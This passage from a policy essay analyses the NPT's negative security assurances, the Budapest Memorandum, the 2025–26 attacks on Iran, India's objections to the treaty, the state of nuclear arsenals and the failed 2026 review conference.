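| United States | NPT members without nuclear weapons that comply with their non-proliferation obligations | The 2018 version reserved a right to adjust the promise | Political declaration; treaty duty in Latin America and the Caribbean only |
| United Kingdom | NPT members without nuclear weapons | States in material breach; may review the promise if chemical, biological or comparable new threats require it | Political declaration; treaty duty in four zones |
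| France | NPT members without nuclear weapons that respect their non-proliferation commitments | The 1995 text also excepts attacks made with a nuclear-weapon state | Political declaration; treaty duty in four zones |
| Russia | NPT members without nuclear weapons, under the 1995 declaration | Attacks made with a nuclear-weapon state; the 2024 doctrine adds the cases described above | Political declaration; treaty duty in four zones |

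These promises may be more than political declarations. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding because France had intended them to be. A lawyer could argue the same about the 1995 declarations, which the five nuclear-weapon states made to win votes for making the NPT permanent. No court has tested this argument, and it is harder to make against a government that reserves the right to review its promise.

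### The commitment trap

Less than a year after the American assurance of 1995, Defense Secretary William Perry told the Senate that the United States would answer a chemical attack with "absolutely overwhelming" force and would not say what kind. Officials called this calculated ambiguity. The United States had renounced retaliation with chemical weapons, so it hinted at nuclear retaliation instead. But the 1995 assurance made no exception for chemical or biological attacks. If a non-nuclear NPT member such as Libya or Iraq had used chemical weapons without help from a nuclear power, a nuclear response would have broken the assurance.

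In *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, the political scientist Sagan (2000) argues that nuclear threats can deter chemical and biological attacks, but that they also encourage proliferation by suggesting to other governments that nuclear weapons are a normal response to chemical ones. Hawks in the American debate accepted only the first effect, and doves only the second. Sagan quotes the arms control lawyer George Bunn, who asked how weaker countries closer to the danger could be persuaded to do without nuclear weapons if the country with the strongest conventional forces insisted that it needed them.

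Sagan's main argument is that a threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack by making the leader who issues it more likely to retaliate if the attack comes anyway. He calls this a commitment trap. Deterrence works if *p* × *C* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance of retaliation that the attacker expects, *C* is the harm retaliation would do, and *G* is what the attacker hopes to gain. Most of what determines *p* is known before a crisis, including the defender's military strength, its interests and the leader's general reputation. A speech gives an adversary no reason to revise its view of these, since every leader has an incentive to sound resolute. A threat can raise *p* only by giving the leader more to lose by backing down.

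Some invented figures show how the trap works. Suppose that without a threat there is a 20 per cent chance of a chemical attack, and a 5 per cent chance that the president would answer one with a nuclear weapon. The chance of nuclear use is then 1 per cent. If a threat cuts the chance of attack to 4 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear reply to 50 per cent, the chance of nuclear use doubles to 2 per cent. If the threat instead cut the chance of attack to 1 per cent, the chance of nuclear use would fall to 0.5 per cent. Sagan's conclusion that the policy makes nuclear use more likely therefore depends on how well the threats deter, which he admits nobody can measure precisely.

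The Gulf War of 1991 is the usual evidence that nuclear threats work. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers had ruled out nuclear retaliation in December 1990, but Secretary of State James Baker deliberately led Iraq to think it was possible. Senior Iraqis later said this was why they did not use their chemical and biological weapons. Sagan doubts this explanation, because Saddam Hussein would rather have claimed to be sparing his people a nuclear attack than admit that he feared for his own position. Baker had also threatened, far more clearly, to remove Saddam's government. Bush's letter to Saddam had also warned against terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, but Iraq ordered terrorist attacks and burned the oil fields anyway.

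After the war, Bush, Baker and others revealed in their memoirs that the nuclear threat had been a bluff. A future president who wants an adversary to take such a threat seriously may therefore have to make it more explicit, which would commit them more firmly to carrying it out.

Sagan's best evidence for the trap is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In September, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. In October, after American aircraft found the missiles, he told his advisers that "last month I should have said that we don't care". Because he had said otherwise, he believed he had to act. His warning had been vague, which suggests that leaders can't reliably avoid the trap by being ambiguous.

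Sagan recommends threatening a devastating conventional reply. In 2010, the Obama administration adopted this policy for NPT members in good standing, but reserved the right to reconsider it if biological weapons became more dangerous.

### The case for ambiguity

Defenders of ambiguity answer that a clear promise shows an attacker how far it can safely go. The 2025 British report says that deliberate ambiguity about "when, how and at what scale" Britain might use nuclear weapons strengthens deterrence. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* similarly justified no longer publishing figures for its operational stockpile by saying that this complicates potential aggressors' calculations. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, endorsed the 2018 American review in a 2026 paper, arguing that adversaries differ too much for one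 fixed policy to deter them all.

They also deny that American doctrine leads other countries to build bombs. Sagan quotes Franklin Miller, a senior Pentagon official, who said in 1998 that such countries want to dominate their region or respond to a neighbour. Some lawyers add that a state which breaks the ban on chemical or biological weapons cannot insist that its victim keep every promise.

The point about motives is partly right, since Israel, India and Pakistan all had local reasons for wanting nuclear weapons. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same words from Washington can change a dictator's mind in wartime. Any deterrence gained through ambiguity also weakens the assurance, because a government that wants every adversary to wonder whether it might use nuclear weapons cannot also convince those without them that it will not.

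### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have fired the warheads without considerable work, although it had the engineers to attempt it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In return it received compensation and a memorandum signed in Budapest on 5 December by Russia, the United States and Britain. France and China issued separate statements. Ukraine's delegate later told the UN Security Council that these statements were among the main factors in his parliament's decision.

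The three signatories promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They repeated the negative assurance, including its exception for attacks made in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. They also promised to seek Security Council action if Ukraine became the victim of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

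Russia broke the promises about borders and force when it seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators had insisted on the English word "assurances" instead of "guarantees", which they reserved for allies, although Ukrainian uses the same word for both. The positive assurance did not apply, because Russia attacked with conventional forces. Russia also vetoed the draft Security Council resolution on the invasion.

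Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Its leaders have made repeated nuclear threats, mostly to keep NATO out of the war, but the memorandum's negative assurance covers only use. Russia could also try to invoke the exception, because Ukraine is fighting with weapons from three nuclear-weapon states. Russia made this argument in general terms in its 2024 doctrine. An exception that originally covered Warsaw Pact or NATO members joining in an attack could then apply to a country defending itself with foreign help.

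In April 1995 Ukraine's delegate hoped that the memorandum could become the basis for a universal and binding document on assurances. Russia has so far kept only its promise not to use nuclear weapons. The memorandum therefore does not show that negative assurances are worthless, though it has become the standard example used to argue this. But Ukraine gave up its warheads mainly to secure its borders and independence, and the memorandum did not protect those. It is uncertain whether the warheads would have protected them. Keeping the warheads would have meant years of expense and isolation for a new and very poor state, and might have provoked a Russian attack sooner.

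### The attacks on Iran

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the sixty days allowed for negotiating a final agreement ran out in August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

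The attackers used only conventional weapons, so the United States broke no negative assurance, and Israel has never given one. The American promise probably didn't cover Iran anyway, because on 12 June 2025, the day before the first Israeli attack, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran denies the breach. In Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026), a report of an October briefing, foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said that a party which had fully honoured its commitments since 1970 had suffered the worst kind of military attack.

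The Iranian parliament has been debating withdrawal from the NPT ever since. In September 2026 one member, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, proposed an urgent bill to withdraw, saying that membership now brought Iran "nothing but harm", according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliament's national security committee, replied that Iran would not leave because higher officials had given instructions not to. He argued that a country should withdraw only once it has a nuclear weapon, because even discussing withdrawal could do it further harm.

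In late October the committee's chairman said the plan was legally ready if the country had the will to carry it out, according to a Chinese business news report, 每经网's *伊朗议会官员：退出《不扩散核武器条约》计划已准备就绪* (2026). In mid-November a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). But on 23 November Baghaei said that Iran was still a party and had not decided to leave, according to Russian state news agency Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不擴散核武器條約》締約國，尚未決定退出* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had earlier said that Iran might withdraw if attacks resumed. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the American midterm elections had made another full-scale attack less likely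 for now.

The threat to leave is therefore a bargaining tool, at least for the moment. According to Xinhua, Rezaei's conditions for ending the war were an end to hostilities on all fronts, the release of frozen assets and the lifting of a naval blockade. None of these concerns nuclear attack. The United States can do Iran enormous damage without nuclear weapons, so a better promise not to use them would offer Iran very little.

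Other non-nuclear-weapon states could draw opposite lessons. NPT membership did not protect Iran, while nobody has attacked North Korea's nuclear sites since it left the treaty. But Iran came under attack because it had enriched uranium close to weapons grade, and a country with no such programme gives its enemies no comparable reason to strike. Trying to build a bomb may be the most dangerous course, as Ardestani's advice implies.

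### Do assurances reduce proliferation?

Most research on this question concerns alliances. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics on many countries with a study of South Korea, and found that states with a security guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and gave it up under American pressure, which included a threat to end US protection. This shows that a guarantee can matter, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the ally's threats to withdraw it.

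A negative assurance offers no protection from other states and gives the state making it no such leverage. It is also harder to study, because alliances cover only some countries, while the main negative assurances went to almost every non-nuclear-weapon state at once, leaving researchers little to compare. *Security Assurances and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012), a volume edited by the American political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, relies mainly on case studies. Its contributors found that assurances sometimes helped but were seldom decisive by themselves, and that much depended on whether the recipient believed them and what else it was offered.

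North Korea fits that finding. In September 2005 the United States stated that it had no intention of attacking or invading the country with nuclear or conventional weapons, which went beyond anything it has promised NPT members in general. North Korea tested its first nuclear device thirteen months later, after a dispute over financial sanctions had stalled the talks. Its leaders may never have meant to stop, or may not have believed an American promise, and stronger wording would not have solved either problem.

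So negative assurances have probably done little to stop governments determined to build nuclear weapons. They may have mattered more to the large majority that did not want the bomb and needed an argument for staying in the NPT, especially in 1995. This is hard to prove, because those countries were unlikely to build weapons anyway.

### Would a binding treaty help?

Non-aligned states have asked for a treaty on negative assurances for decades, and China supports them. They argue that commitments should be reciprocal. A non-nuclear-weapon state has made a permanent legal promise and must accept inspections to prove its compliance. The promise it gets in return is usually only political, and the United States has published three different versions of its own since 2010. A treaty would also replace five sets of conditions with one, and could specify who decides whether a state has lost its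 protection.

The United States, Britain and France prefer to give binding assurances through regional zones, whose members accept additional duties. They do not want a worldwide treaty to protect a government that is cheating on the NPT or preparing a biological attack. Many non-nuclear states are unenthusiastic too. In 2011 the General Assembly's annual resolution on assurances passed by 120 votes to none with 57 abstentions, and Reaching Critical Will notes that NATO and European Union members usually abstain. Their governments rely on the threat that an ally might use nuclear weapons on their behalf. That reliance is growing in Europe, where France announced a larger arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" in March 2026. Poland could see a promise that reassures Egypt or Indonesia as weakening its own protection.

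Making the promises legally binding would not guarantee that states keep them. Russia invaded Ukraine despite being bound by the United Nations Charter, and a government willing to use a nuclear weapon is unlikely to be deterred by another treaty. A binding treaty would be more useful in peacetime, because it would prevent governments from adding exceptions whenever they review their strategy. But they would first have to agree on which exceptions to allow. China accepts none, and Russia's current doctrine would require several. The United States would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has left two of the regional protocols unratified since 1996.

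## What do states object to in the NPT's inequality?

Weak security assurances are one of several complaints that governments make about the NPT. A few object to the two-tier system itself. Many more tolerate it but accuse the five nuclear-weapon states of failing to disarm. Arab governments and Iran complain above all that the great powers apply the rules selectively, and several developing countries resent inspections and export controls that apply to only one side. India, which never joined, has made each of these complaints at some point.

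### India's case against the treaty

In *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain 1968), a note written two months before the General Assembly endorsed the treaty, an Indian ambassador listed four reasons why India had publicly called the draft discriminatory. India objected that the draft did nothing to stop "vertical proliferation" (the growth of existing arsenals), had no real link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear work by states without the weapons, and made only those states accept inspection.

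India abstained when the UN General Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4. *NPT@50*, a history from India's defence studies institute (IDSA), reports that the government said the draft lacked the balance of obligations required by resolution 2028, and dismissed the promise on disarmament as an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". Castañeda of Mexico had used almost the same words to recommend that promise. India also objected that the treaty restricted peaceful nuclear explosions only for states without nuclear weapons. This was its weakest complaint, because nobody can reliably tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a bomb, and India called its own first test, in 1974, peaceful.

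India's reasons were partly self-interested. Haksar (1968), in *Instructions to India’s Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, advised Prime Minister Indira Gandhi to judge by India's own interests, as India had always done. His example was the peace treaty with Japan, which India had refused to sign because it was "unequal and discriminatory". Husain's reference to "publically stated" objections, in a note on security assurances, suggests that the government also had a worry it discussed less openly. That worry was China, against which India could find no outside guarantee it trusted.

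On 11 and 13 May 1998, India tested five nuclear devices. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), a *Foreign Affairs* article by an adviser to Prime Minister Vajpayee, defended the tests. Singh argued that India had kept a nuclear option since 1974 without openly building an arsenal, and could have continued to do so if the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 had not formally legitimised nuclear weapons. In 1996, negotiators made the test ban treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by India and 43 other named states, which Singh considered coercion. He also objected that China was helping Pakistan with nuclear and missile technology without being penalised. He concluded that India had to use its option before other governments closed it off.

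Singh's charge of apartheid was about who was protected by nuclear weapons as well as who had them. He described a club stretching "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", whose members either had nuclear weapons or were protected by an ally's. The United States also protected Japan, South Korea and Australia, and China had its own arsenal. That left only Africa and southern Asia without nuclear protection. Singh asked why deterrence would not work for India if it worked for the West. He said India would accept either disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone, and pointed out that it had joined the biological and chemical conventions.

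The five have never had a good answer to Singh's question, since they can't easily say that nuclear weapons are essential to their own safety but useless to India's. But he overstated India's isolation. He counted all of Latin America as under American nuclear protection, which Brazil and Mexico have never sought, and he called India the only country between two nuclear powers, although Mongolia lies between Russia and China. "Equal security" would also entitle any state with a dangerous neighbour to build a bomb. An Indian critic writing in the South Asian magazine Himal thought the country was militarily safer in 1998 than a decade earlier, and recalled that India's own doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". Other critics suspected the new Hindu nationalist government of courting voters. Singh replied that one small explosion would have been enough to win votes.

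### The exemption of 2008

India built its 1974 device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main nuclear exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to non-nuclear-weapon states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The NPT's parties endorsed the same condition in 1995, as part of the package that made the treaty permanent. India could not meet the condition without giving up its weapons, and its power stations ran short of uranium.

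President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed in July 2005 to find a way around the rule. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and not spread the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. On 6 September 2008 the suppliers, who decide by consensus, exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the states that opposed the exemption until the last days.

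To many NPT members, the deal looked like a reward for staying out of the treaty. States that had given up the bomb and accepted full inspection saw India, which had done neither, receive much the same nuclear trade. Eight Indian reactors stayed closed to inspectors, and imported fuel for the civilian ones left India free to use more of its own uranium for weapons. Supporters of the deal, including the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that it put more reactors under inspection than India would otherwise have allowed. They also thought India had been careful not to pass weapons technology to others.

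The critics were right about the precedent, because the suppliers exempted India by name and set no criteria that another country could meet. Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them. China then sold Pakistan more reactors anyway, saying that an older contract covered them. India got its fuel, but the treaty's cut-off date still excludes it from the recognized nuclear-weapon states. Its application to join the suppliers' group has made no progress since 2016, mainly because China objects that India is not a party to the NPT.

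### Complaints from inside the treaty

When Arab governments complain of selective treatment, they mostly mean Israel, which has an estimated 90 warheads. They consented to the treaty's extension in 1995 because of a resolution that called on every state in the Middle East to join the NPT and accept safeguards. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, notes that none of the resolution's aims has been met thirty-one years later. Rauf, a former IAEA official and a severe critic of the nuclear powers, accuses the United States of sponsoring the resolution while shielding Israel, which he considers the one country blocking it.

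Iran and many non-aligned states also object to NATO's nuclear sharing. The United States keeps about a hundred nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, and pilots from non-nuclear-weapon states such as Germany and Italy train to drop them. Iran says this breaches the treaty's ban on transferring or receiving nuclear weapons. NATO's members answer that the arrangement is older than the treaty and that Americans would control the bombs until the moment of use. Russia may now have a similar arrangement with Belarus, since both countries say that Russian nuclear weapons are in Belarus.

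The recent attacks on Iran have added to this list. According to Rauf, Western governments demanded that Iran give inspectors full access but declined to condemn the bombing of sites that the IAEA had been safeguarding. The agency lost track of nuclear material there because of the attacks. Its board had already found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, but a government could have criticised both Iran's non-compliance and the bombing.

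The complaint that the five have not disarmed is much more widely shared. At the 2026 review conference, Malaysia said they seemed to be trying to "normalise their indefinite possession" of the weapons. South Africa said the treaty's 1995 extension had given them no such right, and Canada, a NATO member, asked them to "honour their word". The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, which includes several American allies, pointed out in its working paper that the treaty has no specific mechanism for holding the five to account on disarmament. It asked them to publish the number, type and status of their warheads and to take other parties' questions on their reports. Non-nuclear-weapon states already have to account to inspectors for their nuclear material.

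### The disarmament record in numbers

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the 1986 peak and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. These figures and the stockpiles in the table below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate by the Federation of American Scientists. Most governments keep the real numbers secret, so the estimates are uncertain, especially for Israel, India and Pakistan.

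| | Warheads available to the armed forces, 2026 | Including retired warheads | Current plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | New missiles, more warheads on each |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | New missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads |
| China | 620 | 620 | Growing faster than any other arsenal |
| France | 290 | 370 | President ordered an increase in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Dropped a planned cut to 180; set a ceiling of 260 in 2021 |
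| Outside the five (India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea) | 510 | 510 | Expansion in most cases |
| Total | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT hold about 96 per cent of the world's warheads. Kristensen and colleagues report that most of the reduction in the global total took place in the 1990s, and that the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. About 2,400 retired warheads remain. The number available for use is rising again, by roughly 130 during 2025 according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

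All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT are modernising their arsenals. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, reports that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos and could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only a quarter as many warheads as either country. Britain plans to buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, reversing its 1990s decision to give up nuclear weapons for its air force. France is preparing a new nuclear air base and, like Britain, has stopped publishing the size of its arsenal. Several of these programmes have run into problems. Russia's new Sarmat missile failed another test in 2025, and the American programme is late and over budget.

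New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was signed in 2010 and expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Congressional Research Service, *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and both governments stopped exchanging data that year. When the treaty ended, Russia offered to stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Kimball wrote in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that the two largest arsenals had no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states were negotiating reductions with each other.

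That was still true in November, when Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may be an opening for such talks. Trump said that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked him to give up 2,000. That would be more than half of the usable American stockpile.

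### How the five defend themselves

The nuclear-weapon states first point to their cuts in warheads. The United States and Russia have eliminated tens of thousands, and no review conference forced them to. But this is a weaker answer to present complaints every year, because the big reductions followed the end of the Cold War and usable stockpiles are now growing.

They also say that disarmament depends on security. Since 2018 the United States has promoted talks on creating the conditions for nuclear disarmament, arguing that governments must first deal with the conflicts that make them want the weapons. At the 2026 conference Britain cited Russia's aggression as the central threat to Europe, and American officials cited China's build-up. China answered that the countries with the largest arsenals bear a "special and primary" responsibility. NATO members add that American protection keeps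 countries such as Germany from wanting a bomb of their own.

This argument has some merit, since no government is likely to disarm alone while its rivals keep their weapons. But the five create most of these conditions for one another. Each can blame the others for its own arsenal, but the group can't use that excuse while it isn't negotiating to change the conditions. Non-aligned states also point out that they gave up nuclear weapons without waiting to feel secure. Mexico objected even to dialogue among the five as a first step, saying that it might "idealise a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons".

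The best argument for the treaty is that everyone gains from having fewer nuclear-armed states. Analysts in the 1960s expected many more than today's nine, and NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world with 30 or 40. A non-nuclear-weapon state benefits from its neighbours' promises to forgo nuclear weapons even if the five never disarm. This is a strong reason to keep the NPT, but it does not justify the five's arsenals, since the same states would gain at least as much if the five reduced them.

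The American delegation said in its closing statement at the 2026 conference, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." According to the United Nations, its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters afterwards that it was simply wrong for the five nuclear-weapon states to assume that others would keep their obligations if the five did not carry out their own under Article VI.

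### Three failed conferences

The parties last agreed on a substantive final document in 2010. The 2015 conference broke down over a plan for a meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt and other Arab states wanted a firm date for the meeting, and the United States, supported by Britain and Canada, rejected a text that Israel opposed, although Israel was not a party to the treaty. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the document because it mentioned Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had seized.

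Diplomats from 130 states met in New York on 27 April 2026 to try again. The quarrel over Iran began that day, when the United States objected to Iran's nomination as a vice-president of the conference, a largely ceremonial post. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early, on 5 May, to leave more time for bargaining. Revisions followed on 13, 17 and 21 May, and the last came at midnight as the final day began. Viet spoke of four versions, but Flatoff and Kimball count five in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), probably because they include the first draft. The text shrank from thirteen pages to eight.

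Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific commitments. Early drafts criticised the expansion of arsenals and mentioned a successor to New START, a halt to producing material for bombs, and no-first-use policies, but later versions dropped or weakened all of this. Rauf compared the last two versions paragraph by paragraph and found many smaller retreats. For instance, the parties would no longer "reaffirm" their commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, but only recall them. Earlier drafts also had the five states answer questions about their disarmament reports in every review cycle. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the final text limited this to one cycle, moved it to a private session and dropped the requirement for discussion.

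The other states did win one argument. The United States wanted to delete support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, but so many delegations insisted on it that the last draft still stressed the need for the nuclear-weapon states to ratify. Viet dropped the paragraphs on nuclear sharing and North Korea, and the reference to safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant, because he saw no prospect of agreement on them. The deletions on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently made to satisfy Russia, upset South Korea, Japan and several European governments.

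On the final morning only one paragraph remained in brackets, the usual sign that delegations have not agreed. It expressed concern about states that break their safeguards agreements, and ended by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran had already accepted most of this in Article II of the NPT. But the word "never" made no exception for lawful withdrawal from the treaty, and the paragraph named no other country. Iran also wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, as an earlier draft had done. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence about Iran and leaving out the attacks.

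When the delegates reassembled at about five in the afternoon of 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus and that he would not submit a text. Submitting one would have made either Iran or the United States block it in public. The American delegate said that his country had been ready to accept the last draft and that Iran was holding the members "hostage". He proposed adopting the part on improving future reviews as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China opposed this. It was the first time that three review conferences in a row had failed, and the next is not due until 2031.

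### How much was due to the tiers?

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the conference's failure, but says North Korea or Ukraine might have wrecked it anyway. Rauf considers Iran only the trigger and blames the refusal to disarm. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British research group BASIC, also describes a deeper strain, in which governments treat the treaty's obligations as separate when they were meant to support one another.

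The tiers alone can't explain why the conferences failed, because the same tiers existed when conferences succeeded. In 1985 the parties agreed on a final document although the world's arsenals were close to their peak and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor four years earlier. Chatham House attributes that success to the United States and the Soviet Union setting aside their quarrels for the sake of the treaty. The states with most reason to resent the tiers did not bring down any of the last three conferences by holding out for stronger disarmament pledges. In 2026 Ireland, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained in a joint statement that they and others had been flexible and the nuclear-weapon states had not. A consensus rule can also produce deadlock without any tiers, as it has in the BWC's working group.

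The Iran dispute was the main reason the conference adopted nothing, though inequality was part of that dispute too. Iran was defending itself against a charge of cheating, but it was also a non-nuclear-weapon state that had been bombed by two nuclear-armed states, one of which is outside the treaty. The treaty's two tiers had more influence on the content of the draft. By the last day the five nuclear-weapon states had removed so much from it that, in Elbahtimy's account, many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether it passed. A draft with firm promises on disarmament would have given dozens of governments a reason to press Washington and Tehran to compromise over one sentence.

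## Does resentment of the NPT's inequality change what states do?

Non-nuclear-weapon states complain about the NPT at every review conference, yet almost all of them stay in it. Some critics conclude that the complaints are a pretext. Christopher Ford wrote in *Haves and Have-Nots* (New Paradigms Forum) that Iran had made the division between nuclear haves and have-nots central to its propaganda and seemed to be preparing an excuse for building a bomb. Tannenwald replied in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) that governments with no interest in nuclear weapons regularly make the same complaints, so these can't all be excuses.

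Both may be right, because resentment could affect some actions and not others. A resentful government could build nuclear weapons, leave the treaty, refuse stronger inspections, withhold support when another state cheats, or block decisions that need its consent. A country that builds a bomb can lose trade and allies and may provoke an attack, while one that declines to sign an optional agreement risks very little. Resentment far too weak to cause proliferation might therefore be strong enough to defeat an inspection agreement.

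### Does disarmament by the five help non-proliferation?

Scholars call the idea that this resentment affects states' behavior the linkage hypothesis. *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf 2012), the most careful analysis of it, separates a direct link from an indirect one. In the direct link, the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states prompt others to build their own. In the indirect link, governments that think the five have broken their promise to pursue disarmament stop helping to enforce the treaty, which makes it easier for another country to get the bomb. Most critics say there is no link. A few fear a reverse link, in which American disarmament would lead worried allies such as Japan to build nuclear weapons.

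Knopf sorted the arguments on both sides under security, bargaining within the treaty's institutions, norms, domestic politics and individual psychology. He found that each side could point to cases the other failed to explain. For instance, if a government fears only a regional rival, the great powers' arsenals do not matter to it unless that rival is a great power, as China is for India. He concluded that some link between disarmament and nonproliferation probably exists and that its strength varies. This rules out only the claim that disarmament never matters.

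Knopf thinks a sense of unfairness is the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation. In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), a summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, he pointed out that governments were asking non-nuclear-weapon states to accept new duties while the five nuclear-weapon states had not carried out their old ones. People who feel cheated often refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would benefit them. But Knopf expected a renewed commitment to disarmament to have a "modest" effect, because so much else influences these decisions. He also doubted that disarmament would weaken allies' trust in American promises to protect them, because his research on security assurances had found that allies judge those promises by the quality of the relationship and the habit of consultation, and pay little attention to the number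 of warheads.

Few researchers have tested any of this with statistics. Introducing a collection of quantitative studies in 2014, Gartzke and Kroenig noted that scholars had seldom examined whether the policies of states or international institutions affect the spread of nuclear weapons. In *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016), Kroenig compared the size of the American arsenal over time with whether other governments explored, sought or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they exported sensitive technology, and how they voted on proliferation in the Security Council. He found no relationship between the number of American warheads and any of these.

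Knopf had already given a reason to discount such a result. He wrote that non-nuclear-weapon states care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the five nuclear-weapon states intend to keep some forever, and that they would value American ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty more than another cut in an arsenal of thousands. This is plausible, and the diplomatic record supports it, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because the United States has never ratified the test ban and none of the five has come close to giving up its weapons. The best available test is the period after April 2009, when President Obama promised in Prague to seek a world without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald credits the speech with improving the mood of the next preparatory meeting, and the 2010 review conference did agree on a final document, but the governments that had been refusing stronger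 inspections continued to refuse them.

### Seeking weapons and leaving the treaty

Good evidence that resentment leads states to seek nuclear weapons would be government records showing that officials decided to build a bomb because the five nuclear-weapon states had not disarmed. A pattern of new weapons programmes starting when the five broke their promises might also be enough. Nobody has found either among the treaty's members. India comes closest, but it never joined the treaty, and its leaders were also worried about China.

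Most studies of proliferation find that governments seek the bomb when they face a serious threat and lack a reliable protector. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Brazil was then outside the NPT and objected strongly to its inequality, but it never built a bomb. The remark doesn't prove that Brazil had no interest in one, since the admiral's own service was secretly learning to enrich uranium at the time, officially for submarines.

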